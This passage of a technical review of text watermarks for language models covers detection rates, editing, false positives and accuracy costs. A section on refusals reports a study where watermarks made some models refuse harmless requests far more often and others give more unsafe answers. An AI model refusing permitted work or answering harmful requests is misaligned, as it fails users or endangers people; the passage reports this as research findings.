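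OpenAI says detection rates are "substantially lower" for mathematics, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words, but gives no figure. The drop could easily be large. If each token in a mathematical passage carried half as much signal as one in a psychology passage, detection at 200 tokens would fall from 80% to about 23%. Solutions to equations are also often shorter than 200 tokens.

Editing weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate was 17%. Replacing a word removes its own signal and changes the context from which the detector recomputes the scores of the next few tokens. If the hash covers the last four tokens, as in Google's experiments with SynthID-Text, and someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 24% of positions keep both their original token and their original context.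 Rewording or translating a text removes most of the watermark, as Rijo notes, so people can easily hide their use of ChatGPT.

### What a positive result means

Suppose a university checks 1,000 unedited essays of about 200 tokens, and 100 of them are watermarked. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of the flagged essays are watermarked. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are watermarked, it catches 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so most of the flagged essays are unmarked.

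| Share of all texts that are marked | Flagged texts that are marked, at 80% detection | Flagged texts that are marked, at 17% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 15% |

A negative result is informative only if the text is unedited. If one essay in ten is marked and the detector catches 80% of marked essays, an unflagged essay has about a 2% chance of being marked. If the detector catches only 17%, that chance is 8.5%, so the university learns almost nothing from a negative result.

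A stricter threshold makes a positive result more reliable but misses more marked texts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detection at 200 tokens would drop from 80% to roughly 53%. If one text in a hundred is marked, the share of flagged texts that are actually marked would rise from 45% to 84%. The stricter threshold is therefore much better suited to accusations of cheating, though one wrong flag in six is still too many for a flag to serve as the only evidence.

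The share of marked texts can also be far lower than the share written with AI. ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default outside the EU, so a university in Canada could have a hundred ChatGPT essays and hardly any watermarked ones. Nearly all of the university's positive results would then be false. Abu-Fadel points out that even a correct positive result does not establish who wrote the text, which is also true of Claude's watermark.

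### Why textGrain is harder to detect after editing

Swapnaneel Bhattacharyya and Soham Bonnerjee of the University of Pennsylvania analysed the scheme soon after its release in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They proved that textGrain with a fixed number of columns, the default, can become undetectable in texts where a good detector would still find a Gumbel-max watermark.

Their theorem describes what happens as texts get longer. In a text of n tokens, let the share of positions that still carry the watermark after editing shrink as n^(−p). Let the probability that the model leaves for tokens other than its favourite shrink as n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. If the entropy budget doesn't shrink as well, a detector can find textGrain when

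p + q < 1/2

and Gumbel-max when

2p + q < 1

In a document of 10,000 tokens where only a tenth of the positions still carry the watermark, p is 1/4. For textGrain, q must then be below 1/4, which means that the model must give tokens other than the most likely one more than about 10% of the probability. For Gumbel-max, about 1% is enough. These figures ignore constant factors, so they illustrate the size of the gap but don't predict detection rates for a real document. When the model is very uncertain and q is zero, both schemes have the same limit.

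In unedited text, the length needed to detect textGrain grows roughly as one over the square of that leftover probability, much like Aaronson's rule for Gumbel-max with the simple sum detector. When text becomes half as uncertain, the sum detector needs about four times as much of it, but better Gumbel-max detectors need only about twice as much. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, no detector based on the scores can improve on this inverse-square growth.

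The cause is the small number of columns. Suppose there are two columns, and a right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%. Each column must hold half of the total probability. Even with β = 1, the coupling can at most put the wrong token's entire 1% into one column, where its chance becomes 2%. Seeing that token can therefore at most double the odds that the text is marked. Under Gumbel-max, an unlikely token is chosen only when its keyed number is extremely high, so its appearance is much stronger evidence.

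In this example, a two-column coupling can use at most 12% of the choice's entropy for the watermark. Ten columns can use 42%, and a hundred can use all of it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove more generally that extra columns help until their number reaches about one over the leftover probability. The software must fill and process a table of B × m cells for every token, so each added column slows generation.

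textGrain leaves part of each choice to ordinary randomness, which must weaken any watermark somewhat, but this does not explain why textGrain is so hard to detect in predictable text. The two statisticians showed this by constructing a scheme that sometimes follows Gumbel-max and otherwise draws a token normally. It preserves the model's distribution and removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain. In their example, the text is unedited and becomes more predictable as it gets longer. The errors of the best detector for their scheme shrink to zero, while the best detector for textGrain does no better than guessing. OpenAI could therefore preserve just as much randomness and still have a more detectable watermark in predictable text.

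They also found that, with a fixed number of columns, the sum detector works wherever detection is possible at all, but its miss rate falls more slowly with text length than it could. Their proposed replacement counts how many tokens score above each of several high cut-offs. It uses the same key and scores as the sum, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing how ChatGPT generates text. The proof concerns long texts, so the gain at 200 tokens might be small.

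### Meta's alternative

TextSeal2, from Meta, keeps variety without blocks, columns or a coupling. It takes the keyed number r that Gumbel-max gives each candidate token and mixes it with fresh noise:

r̃ = Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(r) + √(1 − ρ²) η)

Φ⁻¹ converts r into a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, η is a new random draw from the same curve, and Φ converts the mixture back into a number between 0 and 1. The weights keep r̃ uniform, so the Gumbel-max rule still picks each token with exactly the model's probability. The key fully determines the choice when ρ = 1 and has no influence when ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.95, the rule picks the word favoured by the key about 90% of the time when two words are equally likely, close to textGrain's 89% in the harbour example.

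This takes almost no computation. textGrain finds its coupling by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until the totals are right, and it can't start until the model has produced its probabilities. Meta measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in its own implementation, or 0.5 to 1.5 seconds over a 500-token answer. A minimal version took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds per token. OpenAI's software may well be faster.

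The two schemes differ most under speculative sampling, which uses a draft model. In Meta's experiments, the large model itself supplied about a third of the tokens in the final text. Earlier methods often left these tokens unmarked or marked them with a different key, which weakened the signal. TextSeal2 marks them with the same keys by reusing what remains of the first draw. In terms of waiting times, the draft token is the first event to happen, and the time left until each of the other events is as random as it was at the start.

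Meta compared the schemes on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, at equal variety and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Watermark | Detected without a draft model | Detected with a draft model |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Without a draft model, the differences are within the margin of error. With a draft model, textGrain can reach 84% if it uses OpenAI's method, but each round of checking then yields 5% fewer tokens. TextSeal2 kept the full yield. It also works with two keys. A provider can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker test, while the full test stays private.

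Each developer's tests favour its own watermark. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison. Mistral reports that Keyrings detects 91–95% of 256-token outputs at 0.1% false positives, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, with a similar loss of variety. Keyrings picks a hidden set of keys for each request, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. It is still unclear which watermark is best, but Meta's results suggest that a provider should measure detection with its draft model switched on, because a watermark can look much stronger in a test without one than it will be in use.

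### A staged release

OpenAI applies textGrain much more narrowly than Anthropic applies Claude's watermark, which is used worldwide. OpenAI planned to roll it out to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on all plans, over the weeks after the announcement. Developers anywhere can switch it on for selected models through the API, where it is off by default. OpenAI said it was working with cloud companies to offer the same option through their services.

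Developers who use the API can therefore mark a customer newsletter and leave database queries and tool calls unmarked. That seems sensible, because those outputs are usually too short and predictable for detection to work well. Codex users in the EU don't get this choice by default, although their output includes a lot of code.

OpenAI adopted the watermark because EU law requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and says views on their benefits and responsible uses are still developing. The company said starting in one region lets it learn from real use.

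Access to the detector is even more limited. Researchers and expert organisations can apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without revealing the user, the prompt or the conversation. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web partly because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks, although its tools for checking images and audio are public. That caution is justified given the base rates, because a teacher with a public detector would probably treat every positive result as proof.

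The company also plans to release textGrain as open source and add details to its technical report. Outsiders could then run the same open model with and without the watermark on programming and agent tasks, which they cannot do with Claude. On 6 November, a month after the announcement, Timewell (2026) still described the status as "EU-first, rolling out".

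## Factual accuracy in answers drawn from a supplied document

Researchers have run open models with and without other watermarks. In one such comparison, *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a short passage and asked for facts stated in it. The models made errors under every scheme tested, and they copied fewer facts correctly with a watermark than without one. Many companies use language models for this kind of task, with software that looks up a document and adds it to the prompt so that the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it.

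The passages came from Wikipedia, and each contained at least three facts of the same kind. The questions were divided equally among those asking for numbers, dates and times, identifiers such as names and legal citations, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". Each combination of model, scheme and strength produced 1,000 pairs of answers, with one marked and one unmarked answer in each pair. An answer was wrong if it changed a fact, contradicted the passage or left out something the question asked for. Software compared most answers with the passage, allowing for harmless differences in format, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

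They measure the net accuracy loss, which is the share of answers that go from right to wrong when the watermark is on, minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 71 answers in 1,000 become wrong and 35 become right, the net loss is 3.6 percentage points.

### Losses at equal detection rates

Ye and colleagues adjusted each scheme until its detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of marked answers at a 1% false positive rate. They tested the green list, Gumbel-max, a version of SynthID-Text, SWEET (a green list that skips low-entropy tokens), GumbelSoft (a looser Gumbel-max that gives more varied answers) and DiPmark. DiPmark uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary, then moves probability from tokens at the start of the shuffled order to tokens at the end. These shifts cancel out when averaged over all orders.

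The table gives the net loss in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The last two columns show the loss after two repairs described below.

| Scheme | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection | 90%, repaired | 98%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
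| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results. At 90% detection, the green list lowered their accuracy by 14.4 and 13.7 points, respectively. The loss from the green list grew about sixfold between 50% and 90% detection, and at 98% the model lost more than one answer in five. Accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

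SWEET did worst, although it is designed to protect tokens that the model is fairly sure of. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens had entropy above SWEET's cut-off, so SWEET still watermarked them. SWEET also marks fewer tokens, so it probably had to mark them more strongly to reach the same detection rate.

### How "May 12" becomes "May 21"

In the paper's main example, the passage dates a meeting May 12. The unmarked model copies the date correctly, but the marked model calls the meeting a "session" and gives the date as May 21. Ye and colleagues propose two causes.

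One way a watermark can cause a factual error is by raising the score of a wrong token. Suppose the correct token is "12", and the model scores it 3 points higher than "21", making it about 20 times as likely. If "21" is green and gets the watermark's bonus, while "12" is red and doesn't, a bonus of 2 reduces the lead of "12" to less than 3 to 1. A bonus of 4 puts "21" ahead by the same ratio.

The other cause is the earlier change from "meeting" to "session". When a language model scores the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token contributes. Ye and colleagues argue that after "The session is on", the model gives less attention to "May 12" in the passage, so the right date has a smaller lead even before the watermark adds its bonus.

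To separate the two causes, they watermarked the ordinary words in an answer but not the facts. The model's attention to the passage still fell as the preceding text became easier to detect. They also asked the same question first, second or third in a series of three. With a watermark, attention to the relevant facts was lower when the question came later, but its position made much less difference without one.

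### The two repairs

To deal with the direct push, the first repair uses software to list the names, numbers, dates and other facts in the passage, and exempts them from the watermark. At 90% detection, this cut the green list's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4. Most of the remaining loss came from later parts of the answers, and after about 70 tokens it was larger than the loss the repair had removed.

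The formula printed for this repair doesn't match the description. It withholds the bonus from facts in the passage but still gives it to other green tokens, so it would raise the probability of "21" relative to "12" more often than before. The large improvement suggests that the researchers' software does something closer to the description.

The second repair raises the model's attention to the facts in the passage. Ye and colleagues used separate data to estimate how much attention a watermark takes away at each point in an answer, and the software adds that amount back. Together the repairs cut the loss to 0.9 points. The researchers readjusted the watermark's strength each time to keep detection at 90%, so the improvement did not come from a weaker watermark. The repairs hardly slowed the model. DeCoRe, a general method for reducing factual errors, left a loss of 3.2 points and made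 the model about a quarter slower.

At 98% detection, the repaired green list still lost 6.3 points. In one example, the marked model garbled its report of a patient's glucose readings, writing "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange". With both repairs, it gave the fasting range correctly but left out the other two readings. Both repairs also need a list of the facts that matter. Software can make this list from a supplied passage, but not for a question the model answers from memory.

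### A watermark too strong for short answers

The unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, so the model gave most tokens a probability close to 1. The green list raised perplexity to 3.01 at 50% detection and to 12.98 at 90%. A weak green list on ordinary prose typically raises perplexity by 5 to 10%.

The damage is so large because few words in these answers can be changed safely. One of the printed answers is about 40 tokens long. If half the vocabulary is green, it would contain about 20 green tokens by chance, and a detector must require at least 28 to keep false positives below 1%. To catch 90% of such answers, the watermark must produce about 31 green tokens on average. It therefore has to replace about 11 of the 20 tokens that would have been red, in a text that is mostly numbers and units.

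A sensible provider would not run a watermark that strong on short factual answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all chose distribution-preserving schemes and accept that watermarks are hard to detect in short texts. The 12.9-point loss is good evidence against insisting on high detection rates for such answers, but it is little evidence about the watermarks now in use. Even at 50% detection, the green list doubled perplexity and lowered the score by 2.1 points, so it is a poor choice for this task at any useful strength.

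### Losses that should not exist

The results for DiPmark, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text are more surprising because, in their standard forms, all three preserve the model's distribution, so the expected net loss is zero. Weaker attention can't explain the difference, because the guarantee covers the whole answer, including its earlier words. On average over keys, an unmarked model writes "session" as often as a marked one and is as likely to get the date wrong afterwards.

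Individual answers will still change, but from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, two unmarked runs will disagree on about 9.5% of questions, with each run correct on half of those. Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison of two unmarked runs, which would have shown how many answers change without a watermark.

The three schemes lost only 5 to 8 answers in 1,000 at 50% detection, which chance could explain. Chance is a poor explanation for the results at 90%, where the losses ranged from 2.4 to 7.3 points and all nine combinations of scheme and model got worse. The appendix adds tests of two more distribution-preserving schemes, Unbiased Watermark and TextSeal. With Unbiased Watermark, 7.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 3.9 points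 for the net loss, which is much too narrow for 1,000 pairs. The correct interval is about 1.6 to 5.6 points, which still excludes zero.

A fixed key could make the results less reliable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that no watermark can preserve the model's output distribution across many answers if the same key and context recur. Providers can't avoid this by using a new secret key for every answer, because the detector would have to try them all. With 100 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the detector would wrongly flag 63% of unmarked texts.

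Ye and colleagues don't say how many keys they used. If many of their answers contained the same phrase just before a date, a single key would produce the same random numbers each time and could repeatedly favour the same wrong digit. But another key would be just as likely to favour the right digit. A fixed key therefore adds noise that the confidence intervals don't capture, but it wouldn't be expected to make all nine combinations worse.

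The sampling settings could cause a real loss of accuracy. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and removed unlikely tokens with a top_k of 40 and a top_p of 0.9. If the right token has a probability of 95%, top_p removes all the others, and the unmarked model always chooses it. A Gumbel-max watermark that works from the probabilities before this cut would choose a wrong token 5% of the time. The marked model would then be sampling from a different distribution despite having the same settings. The appendix doesn't give the order in which the researchers applied the watermark and the cuts.

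The most likely explanation is how the researchers raised the watermarks' strength. They tested eight strengths per scheme, but standard Gumbel-max has no strength setting. Once the key accounts for all the entropy in each choice, a distribution-preserving watermark becomes easier to detect only if the text is longer or less predictable. Under the scaling rule in *TTMark* (2026), which matches Aaronson's, raising detection from 50% to 98% would take nearly twice the entropy or about three and a half times as much text.

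According to the paper's appendix, the sampling settings stayed the same "unless an experiment explicitly varies watermark strength or detectability". Raising the temperature would have made the text easier to detect, but it would also have caused errors by itself. A token with a 99% chance at temperature 0.7 has only a 91% chance at 1.4, if there is only one alternative. If the unmarked answers stayed at 0.7, errors caused by the higher temperature would be wrongly attributed to the watermark. The other way to raise detection is to use a version of the watermark that doesn't preserve the distribution, such as a SynthID tournament with three or more entrants per match.

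An independent study suggests that one of these departures is likely. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested the same Llama model on medical exam questions, also at temperature 0.7 but without a top_k limit. The models they tested typically wrote 250 to 450 words per answer. In their standard forms, Gumbel-max reached 91% detection on this model, SynthID-Text 86% and DiPmark 84%. Ye and colleagues report 98% for all three, although their answers were limited to 300 tokens, were highly predictable and came from tighter sampling settings. Rieff and colleagues reached 98% with SynthID-Text on this model only by using three entrants per match, and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 65.0%.

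The attention measurements support the same conclusion. A watermark that preserves the distribution should also leave the model's average attention to the passage unchanged, but Ye and colleagues found that this attention fell under all six schemes as detection rose. Their marked models were probably writing different kinds of answers, which an unlucky key alone would not cause. Repeating the experiment with standard settings and 20 or more keys would settle the question.

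Rieff and colleagues' results with standard settings fit the guarantee fairly well. They ran all three schemes on six models, with 2,000 questions each. Accuracy rose in nine of the 18 combinations and fell in the other nine, with an average loss of 0.4 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 4.3 points with Gumbel-max, 5.6 with DiPmark and 1.1 with SynthID-Text. The Gumbel-max and DiPmark losses are hard to attribute to chance. Rieff and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover a single fixed key.

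Their figures for this model are hard to interpret, however. At 99% detection or above, one table gives a loss of 24.4 points for SynthID-Text and another gives 2.0. The exam questions also came without a source passage, so they don't directly test copying from one.

### Earlier evidence from medical texts

Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) reported in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, a year before Ye and colleagues' work, that watermarks make medical text less factually accurate. They had models continue medical passages, answer health questions and summarise patients' questions. Most of their experiments used Meditron-7B, a small medical model, but they also measured detection and perplexity on two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested a green list, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-edit, which is Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme with one long list of secret numbers.

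GPT-4o judged the texts for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. Its scores fell by 3% to 37%, depending on the scheme and the task. On average, factual accuracy fell by 11.09%, slightly less than coherence (11.58%) and relevance (12.42%), despite the paper's warning that factual accuracy often falls more than fluency.

Six people, including graduate students and medical practitioners, also rated answers with the green list. Their ratings agreed more closely with GPT-4o's on relevance (a correlation of 0.88) than on factual accuracy (0.61). Automatic comparisons with reference texts showed only small differences between answers with the green list and unmarked ones. On one measure of factual consistency, the answers with the green list scored slightly higher.

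The researchers also counted disease names that did not appear in the reference text and differed in meaning from those that did. The rate of these errors rose by 3.1% with the green list, 3.2% with SWEET, 1.8% with EXP-edit and 0.6% with DiPmark. A disease missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since two good answers to a health question can mention different conditions.

The study used each scheme's default settings and did not match detection rates, so it can't show which scheme does least harm at a given detection rate. EXP-edit's scores for continuing a passage fell by 34 to 37%, and its average perplexity rose from 9.7 to 26.6. EXP-edit is meant to preserve the model's distribution, so it should not nearly triple perplexity. Different sampling settings in the marked and unmarked runs are a more likely cause than the one Hastuti and colleagues suggest, which is that EXP-edit's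 way of sampling makes the model behave almost like a different one. A correct implementation would not do that.

Rieff and colleagues call the study's findings unreliable. They object that it used chat models without the message format those models expect, limited responses to 25 tokens and had no paired unmarked answers for measuring invented facts. Hastuti and colleagues describe responses of about 200 tokens in two of their three tasks, which conflicts with the 25-token limit. Whichever length is correct, the lack of paired unmarked answers is a serious weakness, because without them it is hard to tell errors caused by the watermark from those the model would have made anyway.

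Rieff and colleagues compared paired answers, and two doctors helped check their automated judge. They found that strong watermarks that change the model's output distribution clearly did harm. With SynthID-Text at 99% detection, the model Phi-4 produced 6.6 more invented medical entities per 100 answers, up from 0.3. Under various schemes, models recommended "Pentaprazole" instead of the real drug pantoprazole, or wrote about "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. With DiPmark in its distribution-preserving form, Phi-4 produced only 0.1 more invented entities per 100 answers, but the detector caught just 60% of its marked answers.

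### Are exact facts left unmarked?

Providers have said their watermarks largely avoid facts. Anthropic describes its mark as "sparser on factual passages". Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) similarly warns that the company's watermark works less well on answers to questions such as what the capital of France is.

Both descriptions are correct for facts the model predicts with high confidence. But entropy measurements by Ye and colleagues show that models are often uncertain about a number, name or date even when it is in the prompt, and in those cases the watermark still affects the output. In one example from the paper, the passage names the case "Doe v. Smith", but the model with the SynthID-style watermark writes "Doe v. Smithson". The wrong answer had a lower perplexity than the right one (3.31 against 4.17), so a fluency check would have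 rated it higher.

Errors of this kind occurred in 1.7% of the SynthID-style answers. That figure isn't reduced for cases where the watermark happened to correct an error, and an unmarked model also sometimes gets names wrong.

A provider that wants to leave exact facts unmarked needs something like the first repair, which explicitly exempts them. With a green list, exempting them clearly prevents errors. With a correct distribution-preserving watermark, it should not change average accuracy, and it loses some signal wherever the model was unsure. A provider using that kind of watermark would do better to check that marked and unmarked answers go through the same temperature and top_p steps in the same order, and to compare their accuracy under many keys.

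## Exams, translation, reasoning and refusals under a watermark

Copying facts from a passage, the task that Ye and colleagues studied, leaves a model little freedom. In other tasks, the damage a watermark does depends on how the model's probabilities become an answer. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) showed early on that perplexity does not predict this damage.

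They tested LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B on nine benchmarks, using a green-list watermark and two variants. EWD generates text the same way, but its detector gives more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about. SIR picks the green list from the meaning of the preceding text. For their main results, they set each scheme to catch 75% of 50-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate, which requires a strong watermark in such short texts.

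They measured how much of its lead over random guessing a model lost. If accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 80% to 74%, the lead shrinks from 30 points to 24, a loss of 20%.

| Task | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Choosing from fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" | 10–20% |
| Multiple choice between whole sentences | about 7% |
| Short answers to questions about a text | 10–15% |
| Translation into French or German | 5–15% |

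A watermark can lower accuracy on questions answered with fixed labels. The label always follows the same words, such as "Answer:", so the green list stays the same and one label can get the bonus on every question. The bonus for OPT was 1.2, which multiplies the odds of a green label against a red one by about 3.3. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the model answers "no" only when it would have given "no" a probability above 77% without the watermark. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, this colouring occurs for 19% of keys. An unlucky colouring with that probability reduced OPT to random guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions. A one-word label is also far too short to carry a detectable watermark, so the loss of accuracy does not improve detection.

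In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option, without having it write an answer. The options averaged 34 words in one test and 17 in the other, long enough that each contained a similar share of green tokens, so their ranking rarely changed. Exams that ask for a letter from A to D are probably more like the fixed-label case.

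For short answers, the software always took the top-scoring token, which was usually so far ahead that the watermark's bonus seldom changed the choice. When it did, the harm could be serious, because one wrong number can ruin a short answer. Translations have more room for harmless changes. BLEU, the translation score, counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, so it also penalises good synonyms. Some of the drop in BLEU may therefore not matter to readers, although the researchers saw occasional factual errors.

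### Refusing more, or less

Companies also train chat models to tell the truth, refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether watermarks interfere with this behavior in seven models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks at a temperature of 1, which is higher than many products use. Their tests included 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process".

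The direction of the change depended on the model:

| Model | Green list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Refusals of harmless requests up 14.2% | Up 43.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Refusals down 7.0%, unsafe answers up 1.2% | Refusals down 9.1%, unsafe answers up 3.9% |
| LLaMA-8B, Mistral-7B | More unsafe answers | More unsafe answers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | More cautious | More unsafe answers |
| Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-27B | More unsafe answers | More unsafe answers |

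Phi-3-Mini also gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more requests of all kinds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both watermarks lowered the scores of the four smaller models, and the green-list watermark lowered them more. Of the three larger models, only Mistral-Small-24B scored much lower.

A green list can easily cause such shifts because it sorts words into green and red without regard to meaning. A word that would begin a refusal may be red while one that would begin a harmful answer is green.

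The Gumbel-max results are harder to explain, because that scheme should leave the average refusal rate unchanged. Verma and colleagues argue that the scheme limits the randomness, which makes responses develop differently.

A fixed key is a more likely cause. Chat software places the same few tokens before every response. If the hash covers only those tokens, every response starts from the same pseudorandom numbers, and the first word often determines whether the model refuses. Suppose a model can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". Under Gumbel-max with one key, it refuses every request where its probability of saying "Sorry" exceeds a threshold set by the key. Across random keys, that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

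If the model has a 20% chance of refusing each of 680 harmless requests, a threshold of 10% makes it refuse them all, and a threshold of 30% makes it refuse none. The refusal rate averaged over keys is still 20%. Such differences in threshold could produce large shifts in opposite directions in different models, as in the table, but they don't explain why truthfulness fell in all four smaller models.

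A provider can avoid most of this problem by leaving the first few tokens of each response unmarked. This barely weakens the watermark signal in a long answer.

### Keeping the best of several answers

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four marked answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a separate model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two answers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above a single answer, the best of four 1.03 above, and the best of eight only 1.42 above, so most of the benefit comes from the first few answers.

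When a reward model chose the best of four marked answers, truthfulness matched or exceeded that of the unmarked model in nearly every case, and unsafe answers fell. But the researchers compared these chosen answers with a single unmarked one, and an unmarked model would also improve if a reward model chose among its answers. Choosing among answers can therefore make up for the watermark's harm, but the comparison doesn't show that it removes that harm.

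Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity didn't work. With the green list, it didn't improve reward scores at all, which supports Ajith and colleagues' point about fluency.

Generating two answers takes twice as much computation as generating one, plus one pass of the reward model over each. Software can generate them in parallel, so the user waits only slightly longer. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the extra computation could be large unless the answers share their reasoning.

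The method needs several different answers to each prompt, but plain Gumbel-max gives only one. Verma and colleagues therefore modified it to multiply each token's probability by a keyed random factor, rescale the results to add up to 1, and draw a token with fresh randomness. This no longer preserves the model's distribution. When there are two candidates, a token with a 90% probability is chosen only about 82% of the time. By the same formula, a token at 99% drops to about 96%, so the chance of the other token almost quadruples. The reward model might catch a rude or unsafe answer, but it could easily miss a wrong digit. textGrain and TextSeal2 would suit the method better because they vary the answers without this distortion.

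Keeping the better of two answers hardly changed detection. The share of marked texts missed went from 6.5% to 6.4% for LLaMA-8B with the green list, and from 2.5% to 3.3% with Gumbel-max. The largest increase, for Qwen2.5-14B with the green list, was from 6.1% to 7.6%. These detectors wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of unmarked texts, so the effect could be different at the stricter 1% threshold.

### Marking the reasoning or only the answer

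Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared marking both the reasoning and the answer with marking only the answer, using medical exam questions and four open reasoning models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Marking both made outputs up to 69% longer, and the models used medical terms less precisely and repeated themselves. Marking only the answer preserved the quality of the reasoning and avoided the extra length.

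These tests used watermarks strong enough for a detector to catch at least 99% of marked outputs, so they probably overstate the harm from a weaker one. Still, there is little reason to mark hidden reasoning. Outsiders can't run a detector on text they never receive, and customers who pay by the token would pay more for the longer reasoning.

Exam scores can hide damage to a model's reasoning. Phi-4, which writes out its steps as part of the answer, lost only 3.2 points of accuracy under a strong version of SynthID-Text that changes the model's distribution. But the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. A student who read one of those explanations would be worse off even though the answer was correct. Perplexity was no better as a warning, because it rose with watermark strength on every model but did not track the losses in accuracy or reasoning.

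*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonMark, a scheme that leaves the reasoning unmarked and watermarks only the answer. It picks out the tokens that seem to have influenced the reasoning most and summarises their meaning as a direction in the model's internal space of word meanings. Green tokens in the answer then get a larger bonus the closer they lie to that direction.

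On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B scored 70.0% without a watermark, 69.2% with an ordinary green list and 69.9% with ReasonMark. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the scores were 94.0%, 93.0% and 94.0%. The ordinary green list lowered scores by at most one percentage point, so ReasonMark had little room to improve on it.

SynthID-Text did far worse in the same comparison, scoring 52.3% on AIME. In its two-entrant setting, it should have averaged about 70%. It also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 12.7, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used a different setting or sampled the marked answers differently. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the watermark in Gemini or Claude.

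### Models that fill in words in any order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict a token for every blank, fill in some of them and predict the rest again, so they don't write from left to right. This is awkward for a green list, which depends on the preceding token, because that token may still be blank. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026) found that LLaDA-8B chose 39% of its tokens while at least one of the two before them was still blank.

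DLM-KGW, an adapted green list, uses the model's predictions for the blanks to estimate how likely each candidate is to be green. It also favours candidates that are likely to make the next token green. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the meaning of short stretches of text. It tries several ways to fill some of the blanks, temporarily completes the stretch for each, and keeps the filling whose completed stretch best matches a secret target in meaning.

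Ma and colleagues tested both on LLaDA1.5-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | No watermark | Green list | DenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.0 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 76.3 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.3 | 73.6 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 57.6 | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Average | 70.6 | 63.0 | 68.9 |

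DenMark's good average comes entirely from the three multiple-choice tests. At a temperature of 0.1, its candidates for a short answer were probably almost identical, so choosing between them changed nothing, and the answers may have carried hardly any watermark. Candidates for a worked solution do differ, but DenMark chooses between them by meaning, without checking the arithmetic. On the word problems it lost 5.8 points, slightly more than the green list did.

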